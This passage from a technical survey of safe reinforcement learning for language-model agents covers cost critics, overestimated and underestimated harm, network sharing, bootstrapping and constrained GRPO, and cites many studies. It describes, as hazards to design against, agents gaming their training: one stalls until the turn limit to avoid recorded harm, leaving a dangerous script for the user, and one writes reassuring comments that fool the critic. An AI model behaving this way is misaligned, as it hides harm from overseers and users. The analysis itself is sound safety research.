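Overestimates of harm can last longer than underestimates, because the agent stops taking a harmless action that the critic rates as too harmful, so no new episodes show that it was safe. When the critic underestimates the harm of a dangerous action, the agent takes it more often, and the harm that follows eventually corrects the estimate.

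Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, designed a PPO-based method, SMPO, around this concern. It uses three measures against excessive caution:

- The critic's loss includes a penalty on large cost estimates.
- The code clips each estimate to between zero and the budget when it computes the policy's reward.
- The budget starts at twice its final value and shrinks over the first 50 epochs, while the critic is still inaccurate.

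The penalty lowers cost estimates more than its small coefficient suggests. It adds 0.1 times the squared estimate to the squared error, so a lookup-table critic would settle at its target divided by 1.1. With one-step targets, this division repeats at every step, so at the paper's discount factor of 0.99, distant cost fades as if the factor were 0.9. If the agent incurred a cost of 1 at every step of a very long episode, the correct estimate would be 100 and the penalised one about 9. Ridge penalties shrink estimates towards "no harm" in the same way.

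SMPO still kept its cost close to the limit of 25 in simulated navigation. One likely reason is that it adds the critic's estimate to the cost already observed in the episode, so the total rises as harm occurs. This wouldn't help with a single deletion near the end of an episode. When Zhang and Guo removed the penalty, reward was noticeably lower for much of training but reached a similar level by the end, and results varied more between the three runs. The penalty seems to steady training. But they didn't compare the critic's estimates with the true cost, so the experiment doesn't establish that the estimates were too high without the penalty.

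Agents that learn only from a fixed set of past episodes provide better evidence that caution can go wrong. Guo and colleagues compared DRCORL with CPQ, an older method that assigns high costs to unsafe actions and to actions unlike those in the data. In the table, a reward of 0 equals that of the worst episode in the data, a reward of 1 equals that of the best, and a cost below 1 is within budget.

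| Running task | CPQ reward | CPQ cost | DRCORL reward | DRCORL cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −1.01 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71 | 14.7 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Walker2D | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

On Ant, CPQ did worse than the worst episode it learned from, and on HalfCheetah it exceeded its cost limit almost fifteenfold despite its caution. Guo and colleagues attribute its low rewards to its conservatism, though CPQ and DRCORL differ in many other ways. DRCORL also raises its cost estimates, using a confidence bound over several critics and a loss term that rewards higher estimates. A method can therefore overestimate cost and still get good results, and where the critic overestimates probably matters more than whether it does. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies a narrower correction,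 raising cost estimates and lowering reward estimates on generated examples that are unsafe or unlike the data.

### Does the bias carry over to language-model agents?

PPO does not take a minimum over actions, but it still shifts the policy towards actions whose harm the critic underestimates, so it should produce some of the same bias. This is an inference from the mechanism and from the control tasks.

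Suppose a model writes one of two commands with equal probability. Each has a true cost of 0.10, but the critic predicts 0.05 after the first and 0.15 after the second, so its average prediction is correct. Because the first command appears less costly, an update raises its probability to 60%. The average prediction falls to 0.09, while the true cost is still 0.10. With one-step targets, the critic then learns 0.09 for the state before the command. This underestimate is smaller than it would be if the policy had switched entirely to the first command, and new episodes can correct the two predictions before it grows.

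The effect depends heavily on λ. At λ = 1 with complete episodes, the predictions of 0.05 and 0.15 do not affect the choice between the commands. At λ = 0.95 per token, errors in these predictions influence the policy much more.

Selection for actions whose harm the critic underestimates could be stronger or weaker in text than in control tasks. A model can phrase the same command in many ways, which gives it more chances to find one whose harm the critic underestimates. If the critic has learned that scripts with reassuring comments tend to be safe, the policy may learn to write the comments without checking the path. But neighbouring transcripts differ by a single token, so the critic may make nearly the same error on all of them, in which case selection would have little effect. There seem to be no measurements of how much these errors differ.

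Of the tested methods, CPO and PID Lagrangian are the most similar to PPO, because they also learn from fresh episodes and change the policy gradually. Gao and colleagues ran them with λ = 0.95, but with networks only 64 units wide and with costs that occurred many times per episode. ReGuard, the language-model driving monitor, is overconfident, which is an error in the same direction, but the cause is unknown.

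Checking for the bias would take far more episodes in a language-model agent than in these experiments. At a rate of 1 deletion per 500 episodes, the 1,000 episodes that Gao and colleagues used would contain about two deletions, and the standard error of the measured cost would be about 70% of the true cost. In the two-action example, the estimate was a quarter too low. Detecting a shortfall of that size would take about 32,000 episodes, even if it only had to be twice the standard error.

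## Should the cost critic share a network with the policy?

A cost critic can use the policy's internal states as input, but its training loss probably shouldn't change the network that produces them. In a controlled test with transformers, a shared network collapsed when both the policy and the critic updated it, but trained about as well as separate networks when only the policy did. Blocking the critic's updates doesn't stop the policy's updates from changing the critic's estimates, which may be the larger problem for rare harm. The simulated robots in this test and the language-model agents described below all had reward critics, so extending these results to cost critics is an inference.

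### Five arrangements

The main designs differ in which losses can change the backbone that feeds the cost head:

| Design | Input to the cost head | Losses that change this input |
|---|---|---|
| Fully shared | The policy's backbone | Policy loss, reward value loss and cost value loss |
| Gradient-blocked | The policy's backbone | Policy loss |
| Frozen | A backbone that training never changes | None |
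| Two-headed critic | A critic's backbone, separate from the policy | Reward value loss and cost value loss |
| Separate critics | A backbone used only for cost | Cost value loss |

In the gradient-blocked design, the code treats the backbone's output as a constant when it trains the value head, so the head's errors change its own weights but not the backbone's.

### When the value loss changes the policy

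Suppose a fully shared backbone has an internal signal of strength w that is active when the next command deletes files. The policy checks the path first with log-odds of 4w, and the critic's cost estimate is w. At w = 0.5, the agent checks the path 88% of the time and the critic predicts a cost of 0.5.

Nearly all such commands are harmless, so the critic's target is close to 0. If the value loss is half the squared error and the step size is 0.1, it lowers w by 0.1w per update. Suppose the policy loss raises w by 0.02 per update, because checking prevents harm. The two effects cancel at w = 0.2. The agent then checks the path only 69% of the time, and the critic still predicts a cost of 0.2 when the true cost is near 0. The value loss correctly lowers the cost estimate, but because the policy uses the same signal, it also makes the agent check less often.

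A value head has its own weights, so training could lower the estimate by changing only those weights, without changing the signal the head receives. In a fully shared network, nothing ensures this, because the value loss can also change the shared weights. If the value gradient is blocked before it reaches the shared layers, the value loss can change only the head's weights.

*A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2025) compared three designs on simulated robots, with three training runs per design. The policy and critic either had separate transformers, shared one that both losses updated ("without freezing"), or shared one that only the policy loss updated ("with freezing"). The paper's list of designs swaps the last two descriptions, but its discussion and captions match the definitions given here.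 The experiments used TD3, so the critic predicted reward and bootstrapped from stored steps.

The separate and gradient-blocked designs performed similarly. The fully shared design collapsed, and on one running task its gradients kept growing to extreme values while those of the other two designs stayed stable. Kachaev and colleagues attribute the collapse to conflicting gradients, because the policy maximises reward while the critic minimises its TD error.

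Results from TD3 may overstate the danger of sharing a network under PPO. TD3 trains the policy to raise the critic's estimate directly, so a policy that can change the critic's backbone might raise the estimate without choosing better actions. PPO's policy loss sends no gradient through the critic's estimate, because it treats the advantages as fixed numbers. The comparison also combined sharing with old data and bootstrapping, and included no version trained on observed returns. The comparison is good evidence that full sharing can fail badly, but weaker evidence that full sharing would fail in a PPO-trained language model.

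### When a policy update changes the cost estimate

Policy updates can also change the critic's estimates. With a linear value head, the estimate is V = u · h, where u holds the head's weights and h is the backbone's internal state. Every policy update changes h, so V can change even if u stays fixed.

Suppose that right after the agent writes the wrong path, u = (0.8, 0.4) and h = (1, 0.5), so the estimate is 1, which is correct. Training on other tasks then moves h to (0.7, 0.6) for the same transcript. The estimate becomes

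$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.80$$

although the script will still delete the files.

Much smaller changes in h matter at the start of an episode, where the true cost is 0.002. Adding 0.01 to each entry of h raises the estimate by 0.012, which is six times the true value. For a reward critic that predicts a 50% chance of success, the same increase would be an error of about 2%.

New data can correct the head only for the kinds of transcript that keep turning up. Every episode has a start, so an error in the head's estimate there shouldn't last long. An error in its estimate after the agent writes a wrong path lasts until the agent writes another wrong path. If a harm occurs in 1 episode in 50,000, examples of it are on average about 100 batches of 512 episodes apart, and the backbone changes during each batch.

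The test described earlier would misclassify this fault as lag. Freezing the policy also freezes the shared backbone, so the cost head can catch up even if the agent's behaviour, and therefore the true cost, never changed.

### A detached value head in a navigation agent

Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT*, used the gradient-blocked design in an agent built on a seven-billion-parameter multimodal model. The agent finds its way through a simulated dark factory by sound and depth, choosing among four actions for at most 100 steps. Its critic is

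$$V(s_t, b_t) = f\big(\text{stopgrad}(h_t),\, b_t\big)$$

where f is a small network, stopgrad marks the blocked gradient, and b_t is the share of the step limit that remains. The same sound and depth readings can have different values early and late in an episode, which is why the critic needs b_t. A cost critic could use it too, since an agent with one turn left has less time to do harm than an agent with fifteen.

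The critic bootstraps, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 per action. Huang and colleagues took several precautions that bear on the two mechanisms:

- For up to 100 updates, they trained only the value head and left the policy unchanged. This phase ended early if the critic's explained variance exceeded 0.5 three times in a row.
- They kept the base model frozen and trained the policy mainly through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a large model.
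- The value head's learning rate was 100 times that of the LoRA weights, so the head could adjust much faster than its input moved.
- They limited the size of the gradient separately for each group of weights.

The warm-up rule, like SCALE's reliability weight, would need to change if harm is rare, because many batches contain no deletions. A fast learning rate for the head also helps only when there are examples to learn from.

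The agent reached its target in 90.6% of episodes in unfamiliar factories without added noise, which shows that a bootstrapped value head can work on a shared, gradient-blocked backbone. Huang and colleagues justify the blocking by memory use and gradient interference, but they report no version without it, so the result doesn't show that blocking was necessary. The critic also never has to handle a transcript of thousands of tokens, because each action is a single choice and the prompt lists at most the last eight actions.

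### A small head on a frozen backbone

A frozen backbone avoids both mechanisms, but the head can then use only what the backbone already represents. *TRIAGE* (2026) tested a head of this kind as a baseline for language-model agents. The head is one linear layer with a few thousand weights, and it makes a prediction at the end of each tool or environment reply. It learns from the final outcome r, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For step k of an episode with T steps, its target is

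$$y_k = \gamma^{T-k}\, r$$

with γ at 0.95 or 0.9 depending on the task. The target contains no predictions, so the head doesn't bootstrap. Training adds a small multiple of the change in predicted value from one step to the next to GRPO's advantage.

The paper's main method, also called TRIAGE, replaces the value head with a second language model. That model labels each action as progress, useful exploration, no progress or regression, and training gives each label a fixed credit. The table gives success rates in percent for a seven-billion-parameter agent.

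| Method | ALFWorld | Search-QA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6 | 43.3 | 70.1 |
| PPO with a learned critic | 81.7 | 45.3 | 71.5 |
| GRPO with the frozen-backbone value head | 85.2 | 46.8 | 70.8 |
| TRIAGE's role labels | 87.5 | 48.1 | 77.2 |

The small head beat PPO's critic by 3.5 points on ALFWorld, or about three standard errors, with ten runs per method. The difference on WebShop was within the noise, and Search-QA had only one run. The ALFWorld result suggests that a few thousand trained weights can be enough for useful credit assignment. But the PPO agent also used a different advantage and update, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the backbone.

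*TRIAGE* also leaves unclear what "frozen" means. It describes the backbone as shared with the policy and frozen throughout training, although GRPO is training that same policy. If the value head reads from a separate frozen copy of the backbone, the features it receives for a given text stay fixed. If the method only stops the value gradient from reaching the backbone, policy updates can still change the backbone and shift the value estimates. Computing credit with a slowly updated copy of the head, as the method does, wouldn't prevent this.

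In WebShop, agents often clicked an option they had already selected, which left the page almost unchanged. According to the paper, the head received nearly the same targets for the useful click and the redundant one, so it gave them nearly the same credit. This weakness could be serious for a cost critic, because a wrong path in a deletion command may differ from the correct one by a few characters in a transcript of thousands of tokens. If the frozen backbone doesn't represent that difference in a form that a linear layer can pick up, training the head on more deletions won't teach it to predict the harmful ones.

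### Reward and cost heads on one critic

Moving the critic to its own backbone protects it from policy updates, but the reward and cost heads can still interfere with each other. Their errors differ greatly in size. Suppose the agent completes half of its tasks and deletes files in 1 episode in 500. If each head predicts its average at the start of every episode, the mean squared error is 0.25 for reward and 0.002 for cost. The reward head then contributes about 125 times as much to the combined loss, and the backbone will mostly learn features that predict success.

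Multiplying the cost loss by 125 makes the cost and reward heads' errors equal on average, but the cost head's error then comes in bursts. Its weighted error is tiny on a harmless episode but about 125 on an episode with a deletion, which is 250 times the typical reward error of 0.5. One such deletion can abruptly change the features that the reward head depends on.

Even separate networks can interfere with each other if the code limits the combined size of their gradients. If that limit is 0.5, the policy's gradient has size 0.3, and a deletion produces a cost gradient of size 10, the code scales both gradients down twentyfold, so the policy hardly learns from that batch. Limiting each network's gradient separately, as in ADAPT, prevents this.

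The closest experiment on separate heads comes from image generation. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) trained a model on three rewards at once: how well an image matches its prompt (CLIP), how much people would like it (HPSv2.1), and whether it contains the right objects in the right arrangement (GenEval). The critic started as a copy of the image model. They compared a version with a separate value head for each reward to one with a single head for all three.

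| Value heads | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per reward | 0.2896 | 0.3441 | 0.4986 |
| One for all | 0.2804 | 0.3138 | 0.4238 |

Separate heads did better on every reward, by 3% on CLIP, 10% on HPSv2.1 and 18% on GenEval. Liang and colleagues attribute the single head's slow progress to the rewards having different scales and measuring different visual qualities. All three rewards were common compared with a deletion, and fully separate critics weren't tested. The experiment therefore supports separate heads over a single head, but it doesn't show whether they are enough when one signal is very rare.

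Separate reward and cost heads also help in constrained training because μ, the weight on cost, changes over time. A single head would have to predict the reward minus μ times the cost. Suppose the expected reward after a wrong path is 0.5 and the expected cost is 1. When μ rises from 1 to 2, the correct combined value drops from −0.5 to −1.5, and a single head has to relearn it from new data. With two heads, the correct predictions stay at 0.5 and 1, and the code can apply the new μ immediately.

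### What sharing can gain

The case for sharing goes back well before language-model agents. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with varying levels. They found it critical there for the policy and the reward critic to share features, and PPO did worse with separate networks. They also found that the two objectives interfered with each other, and designed a method to get the shared features with less interference:

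1. For 32 rounds, the policy and the critic train as separate networks.
2. An extra value head on the policy network then learns the critic's targets and updates the whole policy network, while another loss keeps the policy's behaviour close to what it was.
3. The cycle repeats.

"Phasic Policy Gradient" alternates between two steps. The first trains the policy and the value function in separate networks, and the second trains the policy network to predict value as well, while keeping its policy close to what it was. This method needed significantly less data than a well-tuned PPO with a shared network, but running the second step too often hurt performance. Using two networks took about twice as many parameters. A single-network version did almost as well by blocking the value gradient from the shared layers during the first step and letting it through only in the second.

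Procgen agents learn to interpret images from scratch, so the value loss helps build features that the policy lacks. A pretrained language model already has rich features, so the benefit may be smaller. The better evidence for sharing features in language-model agents comes from critics with more than one head. Training SCALE's success head raised the agent's scores even when the policy didn't use the head's predictions for credit assignment. A cost head might also benefit from features learned for reward, which has far more examples than cost.

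Joint training can also be efficient. In *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026) train agents for two-player board games by minimising the sum of a policy loss and a value loss over shared weights. Averaged over five games, their agent reached a 50% win rate against reference opponents with a quarter of the simulated moves that the strongest competing method needed. They credit this to their policy update and value targets, not to the shared weights. Their setting is favourable because the agent uses fresh data and every game ends with a clear result between −1 and 1.

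Cobbe and colleagues found that one pass over each batch was close to optimal for the policy, while the value function benefited from many more. This advantage of separation seems especially relevant to rare harm, because a separate cost critic could train repeatedly on the few transcripts that contain a deletion without also training the policy further on old data. The critic could still overfit to those transcripts, since a handful of deletions may share details unrelated to the danger.

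### Memory for a seven-billion-parameter model

Memory is the main practical reason to share a network. The totals below are calculated, not measured. They assume 16 bytes for each trained weight (2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a more precise copy and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps) and 2 bytes for each frozen weight. They cover the policy and its critics but leave out text generation, intermediate results and target copies.

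| Design | Backbones in memory | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fully shared or gradient-blocked | 1 trained | 112 GB |
| Frozen | 1 trained, 1 frozen | 126 GB |
| Two-headed critic | 2 trained | 224 GB |
| Separate reward and cost critics | 3 trained | 336 GB |

The value heads themselves add almost no overhead. The frozen design may also add little, because many training pipelines already keep a frozen copy of the starting model and penalise the policy for diverging from it. A cost head could use that copy's internal states, which the pipeline computes anyway.

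Separate critics can also need much less memory than the table suggests. A critic with 1.5 billion parameters takes 24 GB, so a full-size policy with two such critics would need 160 GB. With LoRA, the policy and both critics could each have their own matrices on one frozen base model. The base takes 14 GB, and matrices of the size used in ADAPT have only a few million weights, so the policy and both critics would fit in about 15 GB. Each would still need its own pass through the model, so LoRA would save memory but not computing time. This setup would prevent both gradient conflict and feature movement if the critics run without the policy's matrices.

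### What has been tested in language-model agents

The gradient-blocked design has worked in ADAPT with a bootstrapped reward critic. TRIAGE's small head has worked with observed returns, on a backbone that was either frozen or gradient-blocked. SCALE and VETTA each put two value heads on one critic, but both heads predicted task reward or success. Safe RLHF estimated separate advantages for reward and cost, but on single responses. The direct comparison of shared and separate networks used simulated robots, and the comparison of separate and single value heads used image generation. No published experiment seems to compare these designs for a cost critic in a multi-turn language-model agent.

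With so little evidence, the safest choice seems to be a small separate cost critic or separate LoRA matrices on a frozen base. If the critic must share the policy's backbone, developers can measure how much policy updates disturb it without waiting for harm to occur. They can store a few hundred transcripts, including some handwritten ones that contain a wrong path, and run them through the network before and after a policy update. If they leave the value head unchanged, any change in the predictions comes from the backbone.

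## How much should training rely on bootstrapped cost estimates?

Training should probably rely very little on bootstrapped cost estimates. When episodes run to their real end, a cost critic can learn from observed harm alone, and the policy update can still use the critic's predictions to estimate which steps led to harm. Dropping the critic removes its errors but leaves most training on rare harm without a cost signal. The language-model experiments below concern reward critics, and the safety-critic experiments used simulated or real robots, so applying these results to cost critics for language-model agents is an inference.

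### Starting the critic near the right value

The smallest change is to start the critic with sensible predictions. In *Darwin Mobile Agent*, Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to operate cloud-hosted Android phones. The eight tasks included setting an alarm and turning on the dark theme, with at most 32 actions per episode. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and PPO used γ = 1 and λ = 0.95 per token.

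With a randomly initialised critic, the policy collapsed immediately. True values lie between 0 and 1, but an untrained value head can predict numbers far outside that range, and the policy then learns from those errors. Two remedies each prevented the collapse:

- For the first 30 training steps, the code trained only the critic, with λ = 1, and left the policy unchanged.
- The value head started with a bias of 0.1, so that it predicted about 0.1 everywhere. The policy could then start learning at once, and it learned faster than with the warm-up.

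A constant prediction affects only the last TD error, so an episode's final token gets an advantage of 0.9 after a success and −0.1 after a failure. The advantage shrinks by 5% with each earlier token, so the signal reaches only the last few dozen tokens, but it has the correct sign. Beechey and colleagues still recommend a warm-up in case the chosen constant is wrong.

For the cleanup example, the constant should be 0.002. A linear value head with all its weights at zero predicts 0, which is already close. A sigmoid head with zero weights predicts 0.5, which is 250 times too high, so it needs a bias of ln(0.002/0.998), or about −6.2.

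A warm-up can set the general level of the critic's estimates for a rare harm, but it can't teach the critic much about which situations are dangerous. At 256 actions per training step, the 30-step warm-up covers about 240 full-length episodes. If 1 episode in 500 contains a deletion, a warm-up of that size has a 62% chance of containing none.

Yuan and colleagues use a longer version for maths problems. They keep sampling responses from a fixed policy and train the critic on observed outcomes until it converges, then save it for later runs. For harm, 50,000 sandboxed episodes would provide about 100 deletions. Running them would be expensive, but a developer could reuse the resulting critic in every run that starts from the same model.

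### Episodes that stop early

Beechey and colleagues also tested two ways to handle episodes cut short by an outside fault, such as a system crash. One used the critic's prediction for the missing part, and the other treated the cut as a real ending with a future value of zero. The agent learned faster and reached a higher success rate with the second method. They conclude that a predictable, pessimistic error may be safer than an unreliable prediction, although the evidence is a single pair of training curves.

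A developer shouldn't use this setting for a cost critic. Zero is the worst possible value for task success but the best for harm, so using it would hide any danger that hadn't yet caused damage.

When a turn limit cuts off the episode, the agent can also learn to exploit that limit. Suppose the agent has written the wrong path into a script, and finishing the task would bring an expected reward of 0.5 but certainly cause a deletion. If the agent lists folders until the limit instead, both the reward and the recorded cost are zero. With a weight of 1 on harm, stalling scores 0 and finishing scores −0.5. Training would then favour stalling, which leaves a dangerous script for the user to run.

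Counting every episode that stops early as certain harm also fails. If 5% of episodes stop early, the estimate at the start of an episode rises from 0.002 to about 0.052, and the agent learns mainly to avoid the limit.

There are better options for cost:

- **Waiting for the real ending.** In their main experiments, Beechey and colleagues keep unfinished episodes in a buffer and train only on complete ones. This makes some of the data older. Learning was about as good with 32 phones as with 8, even though more phones meant more old data. Waiting can't recover an episode that crashed.
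- **Leaving the episode out.** This is safe only if the cut has nothing to do with the danger. If deleting the wrong files crashes the machine, the worst episodes disappear from the training data.
- **Finishing a random sample.** The code could let 1 in 10 cut-off episodes continue in a sandbox and count each of them ten times. The average would be right, but noisier.
- **Bootstrapping only at the cut.** A critic trained on finished episodes can supply the missing value. This preserves the dangers it already recognises and misses the others. If every episode stops at the same turn, no finished episodes correct the prediction there, and the estimates could run away as described earlier.

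Running a sampled episode to its end seems the best way to estimate harm when the environment allows it, because only a complete episode can reveal a danger that was absent from the critic's training data.

### Observed outcomes for the critic, predictions for the policy

Training can use one λ for the critic's targets and another for the policy's advantages. Yuan and colleagues suggest 1 for the critic and 0.95 for the policy. The critic then fits observed outcomes by ordinary regression, while the lower λ gives the policy a less noisy signal. Using separate λ values and pretraining the critic raised PPO's score on a set of competition maths problems from 5.6 to 49.0. In ablations, the researchers found both changes essential.

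In the cleanup example, this means cost no longer has to propagate slowly backwards through the transcript. One observed deletion immediately sets the target to 1 for every token after the wrong path.

The policy still depends on the critic, because at λ = 0.95 per token the update penalizes the wrong path only if the critic's prediction rises there. When λ is below 1, the critic's later predictions replace real outcomes, so errors in them bias the policy update. Yuan and colleagues argue that plugging in any value function adds no bias, but this is true only of the prediction subtracted as a baseline. A cautious developer could start the policy's cost λ at 1 and lower it only when the critic's predictions on known dangerous transcripts match what happened.

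Learning from outcomes also requires recognising harm. Beechey and colleagues used a language model to judge success, and it agreed with human labels on about 90% of episodes. That is good enough for a task that succeeds fairly often. But if deletions occurred in 1 in 500 episodes and a judge wrongly flagged just 1% of harmless episodes, it would raise about five false alarms for every real deletion.

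### Stopping at a random point

Training can't always wait for an episode to end. A robot may operate continuously, and its developers may want to update the critic before anything has gone wrong. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this case, tested on humanoid robots that had to keep their balance and avoid obstacles.

Their critic predicts the worst level that a danger signal will reach, not a sum of costs. If each step's signal is 0 or 1 and an episode has at most one harm, the two are the same. The target for a state comes from three steps:

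1. The code draws a random number of steps n, with probability (1 − λ)λ^(n−1). The average is 1/(1 − λ), or 100 steps at λ = 0.99.
2. It takes the highest danger signal observed over those n steps.
3. With probability δⁿ, it also includes the critic's prediction for the state where it stopped. Otherwise it ignores everything after that point.

The share of targets that contain a prediction is therefore

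$$\mathbb{E}[\delta^n] = \frac{\delta(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda\delta}$$

At λ = 0.99 and δ = 0.95, this is 16%. One update can pass on at most that share of an error, so the update is a contraction for any δ below 1. With an ordinary discount, a developer has to weaken the contraction to get closer to the true value. Chen and colleagues report that the method predicted the limits of safety and the remaining margin significantly better than one-step bootstrapping.

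But ignoring the future after the stopping point makes the estimate too optimistic, just as putting zero at a cut-off does. With these settings and turns as steps, a perfectly trained critic would predict 0.96 instead of 1 right after the wrong path, which is only slightly too low. With tokens as steps, it would predict almost 0.

Chen and colleagues also trained a critic on the complete observed outcomes. They treat it only as an ideal for comparison, because real operation rarely divides into episodes that settle whether the robot stays safe. Many text tasks have a clear end, so developers of language-model agents can often train a critic this way, though roboticists consider it impractical for robots.

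### Predicting harm within a fixed window

Another way to avoid bootstrapping is to train the critic to predict over a shorter horizon. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would fail within the next H steps. The labels come directly from what happened in those steps. An extra loss term discourages abrupt changes between neighbouring predictions, but it doesn't replace the labels.

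A filter uses the critic's output to adjust risky actions before the robot carries them out. Under noisy actions, sudden pushes and uneven ground, the robot succeeded more often with this filter than with PPO alone or an older kind of learned filter. The best window was 25 steps, or half a second. Shorter windows missed failures that took longer to develop. At 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, and the results got worse.

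The cleanup agent would need a much longer window relative to its episode. With a five-turn window, the critic could not predict the deletion until the start of turn 14, long after the mistake in turn 3. To predict it right after the mistake, the critic would need a 15-turn window.

A short window helps with cut-off episodes. If an episode stops at turn 15, a five-turn label is known for each of the first 11 turns, and the code can skip the rest. A 15-turn window is long enough to catch this mistake, but its label is known only for turn 1, so it loses most of that advantage.

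Failures become rare as the robot improves, so Ju and colleagues also store safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of each batch from each. This keeps old failures in the critic's training data. Oversampling unsafe examples is much less risky here than with a bootstrapped critic, because the labels come from observed outcomes.

However, oversampling harmful examples inflates the predictions. Suppose half the examples in each batch are harmful when the true share is 1 in 500. The code must then divide the predicted odds by 499 to recover real probabilities. A prediction of 50% becomes 0.2%, and 90% becomes 1.8%. A filter could work without this correction if its threshold were tuned, but comparing predictions with a cost budget requires it. The correction also doesn't fix the problem that some stored failures come from older policies.

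### Extra attempts where the critic is probably wrong

Developers can also improve the critic by gathering more outcomes from chosen points in an episode. *FOCUS* does this for language-model agents whose episodes are too long to fit in the model's input. The agent replaces its transcript with a summary from time to time, and the method can restart from any of these summaries.

After some initial episodes, the method repeatedly picks the point where one more continuation should most reduce the critic's error. It then blends the critic's prediction V with the average result Ḡ of the n continuations from that point:

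$$\tilde V = \frac{V + n\,\bar G}{1+n}$$

The policy gets credit for the change in this blended value from one summary to the next. The critic trains on Ḡ, which includes the blended values of later points, so the method still bootstraps, but real outcomes correct each prediction.

The table gives accuracy in percent for a nine-billion-parameter model. VinePPO, one of the comparison methods, has no critic and estimates values only from extra continuations. All three methods could generate the same amount of text per training step.

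| Benchmark | GRPO | VinePPO | FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (difficult searches) | 48.2 | 46.6 | 55.4 |
| DeonticBench (applying legal rules) | 52.4 | 49.4 | 56.5 |
| LocBench (finding the code to change) | 70.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |

The 90% interval for the lead over GRPO runs from 2.4 to 12.1 points on the search benchmark and from 0.6 to 7.7 on the legal one. On LocBench, it includes zero. These intervals account for variation in the choice of test questions but not between training runs. With a 27-billion-parameter model, the lead on DeonticBench shrank to 2 points, and its interval also included zero.

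VinePPO scored below GRPO on all three benchmarks, which suggests that extra continuations aren't enough without a critic trained on their results. Choosing the continuations' starting points at random also lowered the score on DeonticBench, from 56.5 for the full method to 52.7. A rule that selected points with mixed outcomes scored 55.9, so the exact rule may matter little.

The rule behaves very differently for rare harm. After a point has N observed outcomes, its priority is

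$$g = \frac{2\hat e^2 + (N-1)\hat\sigma^2}{(1+N)^3}$$

where ê² is the estimated squared error of the critic's prediction and σ̂² is the estimated variance of the next outcome. Suppose the critic predicts 0.002 at a point with one observed outcome. If that outcome was harmless, the priority is about 0.00008. If it was a deletion, the priority is 0.083, about 1,000 times higher.

The method would therefore run many extra attempts once a deletion had occurred, which could be very efficient. In the cleanup example, continuations from after turn 3 almost always end in a deletion and continuations from before it almost never do, so about five well-chosen restarts would locate the mistake. But the method would run almost no extra attempts for a danger that the critic rates as negligible and that hasn't yet caused harm. The environment must also allow restarts, which means restoring the deleted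 files along with the transcript.

### Critics that miss the turning point

Training a critic on observed outcomes doesn't guarantee that its predictions change in the right places. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined reward critics for maths reasoning with γ = λ = 1, so bootstrapping can't explain their errors. It compared changes in the critics' predictions with changes in the success rate of sampled continuations.

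In one response, the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. The chance of a correct answer fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036. Across many responses, the critic got the direction of change right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, slightly worse than guessing. A cost critic with this fault could predict the average deletion rate well even if its estimate didn't change in response to the wrong path.

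Their remedy changes the form of the critic. An ordinary value head predicts each value separately. In TPPO, the network outputs an increment f at each token, and the prediction is the running total passed through a sigmoid:

$$V(s_t) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\Big)$$

This form follows from Bayes' rule. If R is 1 for success, then for a fixed policy

$$\operatorname{logit} V(s_{t+1}) - \operatorname{logit} V(s_t) = \log \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

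where logit V is the logarithm of the odds, V/(1 − V). A token raises the odds of success to the extent that it is more common in successful continuations than in failed ones. The training labels are still just the final outcomes.

TPPO beat PPO on maths by 7.0 points with a four-billion-parameter model and by 8.4 points with an eight-billion-parameter one. Its critic improved much less, getting the direction right 52.71% of the time against 50.70% for an ordinary critic when the policy was held fixed and both used the same loss function. It is hard to tell whether such a small improvement explains the whole gain in maths scores. The change from squared error to cross-entropy may also have contributed, although it made almost no difference to how often the critic got the direction right.

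A running total is attractive for predicting harm because a single large increment at the wrong path could raise the prediction from 0.002 to 0.998 (a jump of 12.4 in log-odds), and the prediction would stay there as long as later increments were close to zero. But small errors can add up here too. If each of the next 4,500 increments were 0.001 too low, the prediction would fall from 0.998 to about 0.85 by the time of the deletion. Training pushes against this slide because each increment affects every later prediction and so gets corrected by all of them.

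An agent version would also need a separate increment for each tool reply, because a reply can change the risk before the agent writes anything, for example by containing a password. Wang and colleagues tested only tasks without tool replies.

### Training without a critic

When GRPO includes a cost, it can combine reward and cost either before or after comparing the attempts in a group. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows why the order matters.

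Take a group of 16 attempts in which half succeed and one does harm, and suppose that success and harm are uncorrelated. The standard deviation is 0.5 for reward and 0.24 for cost. If the code first computes reward minus μ times cost and then divides by the standard deviation of the result, the effective weights are as follows:

| μ | Weight on standardised reward | Weight on standardised cost |
|---|---|---|
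| 1 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

Raising μ tenfold only about doubles the pressure against harm and cuts the pressure to do the task by more than three-quarters. The size of the change also depends on what happened in each group. Girgis and colleagues instead standardise reward and cost separately, then combine them. In a grid game, a driving benchmark and a maths task, this method satisfied the constraints more reliably, with equal or better task performance.

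*SafeDojo* applies the idea to robot control. For attempt i in a group of 16, the advantage is

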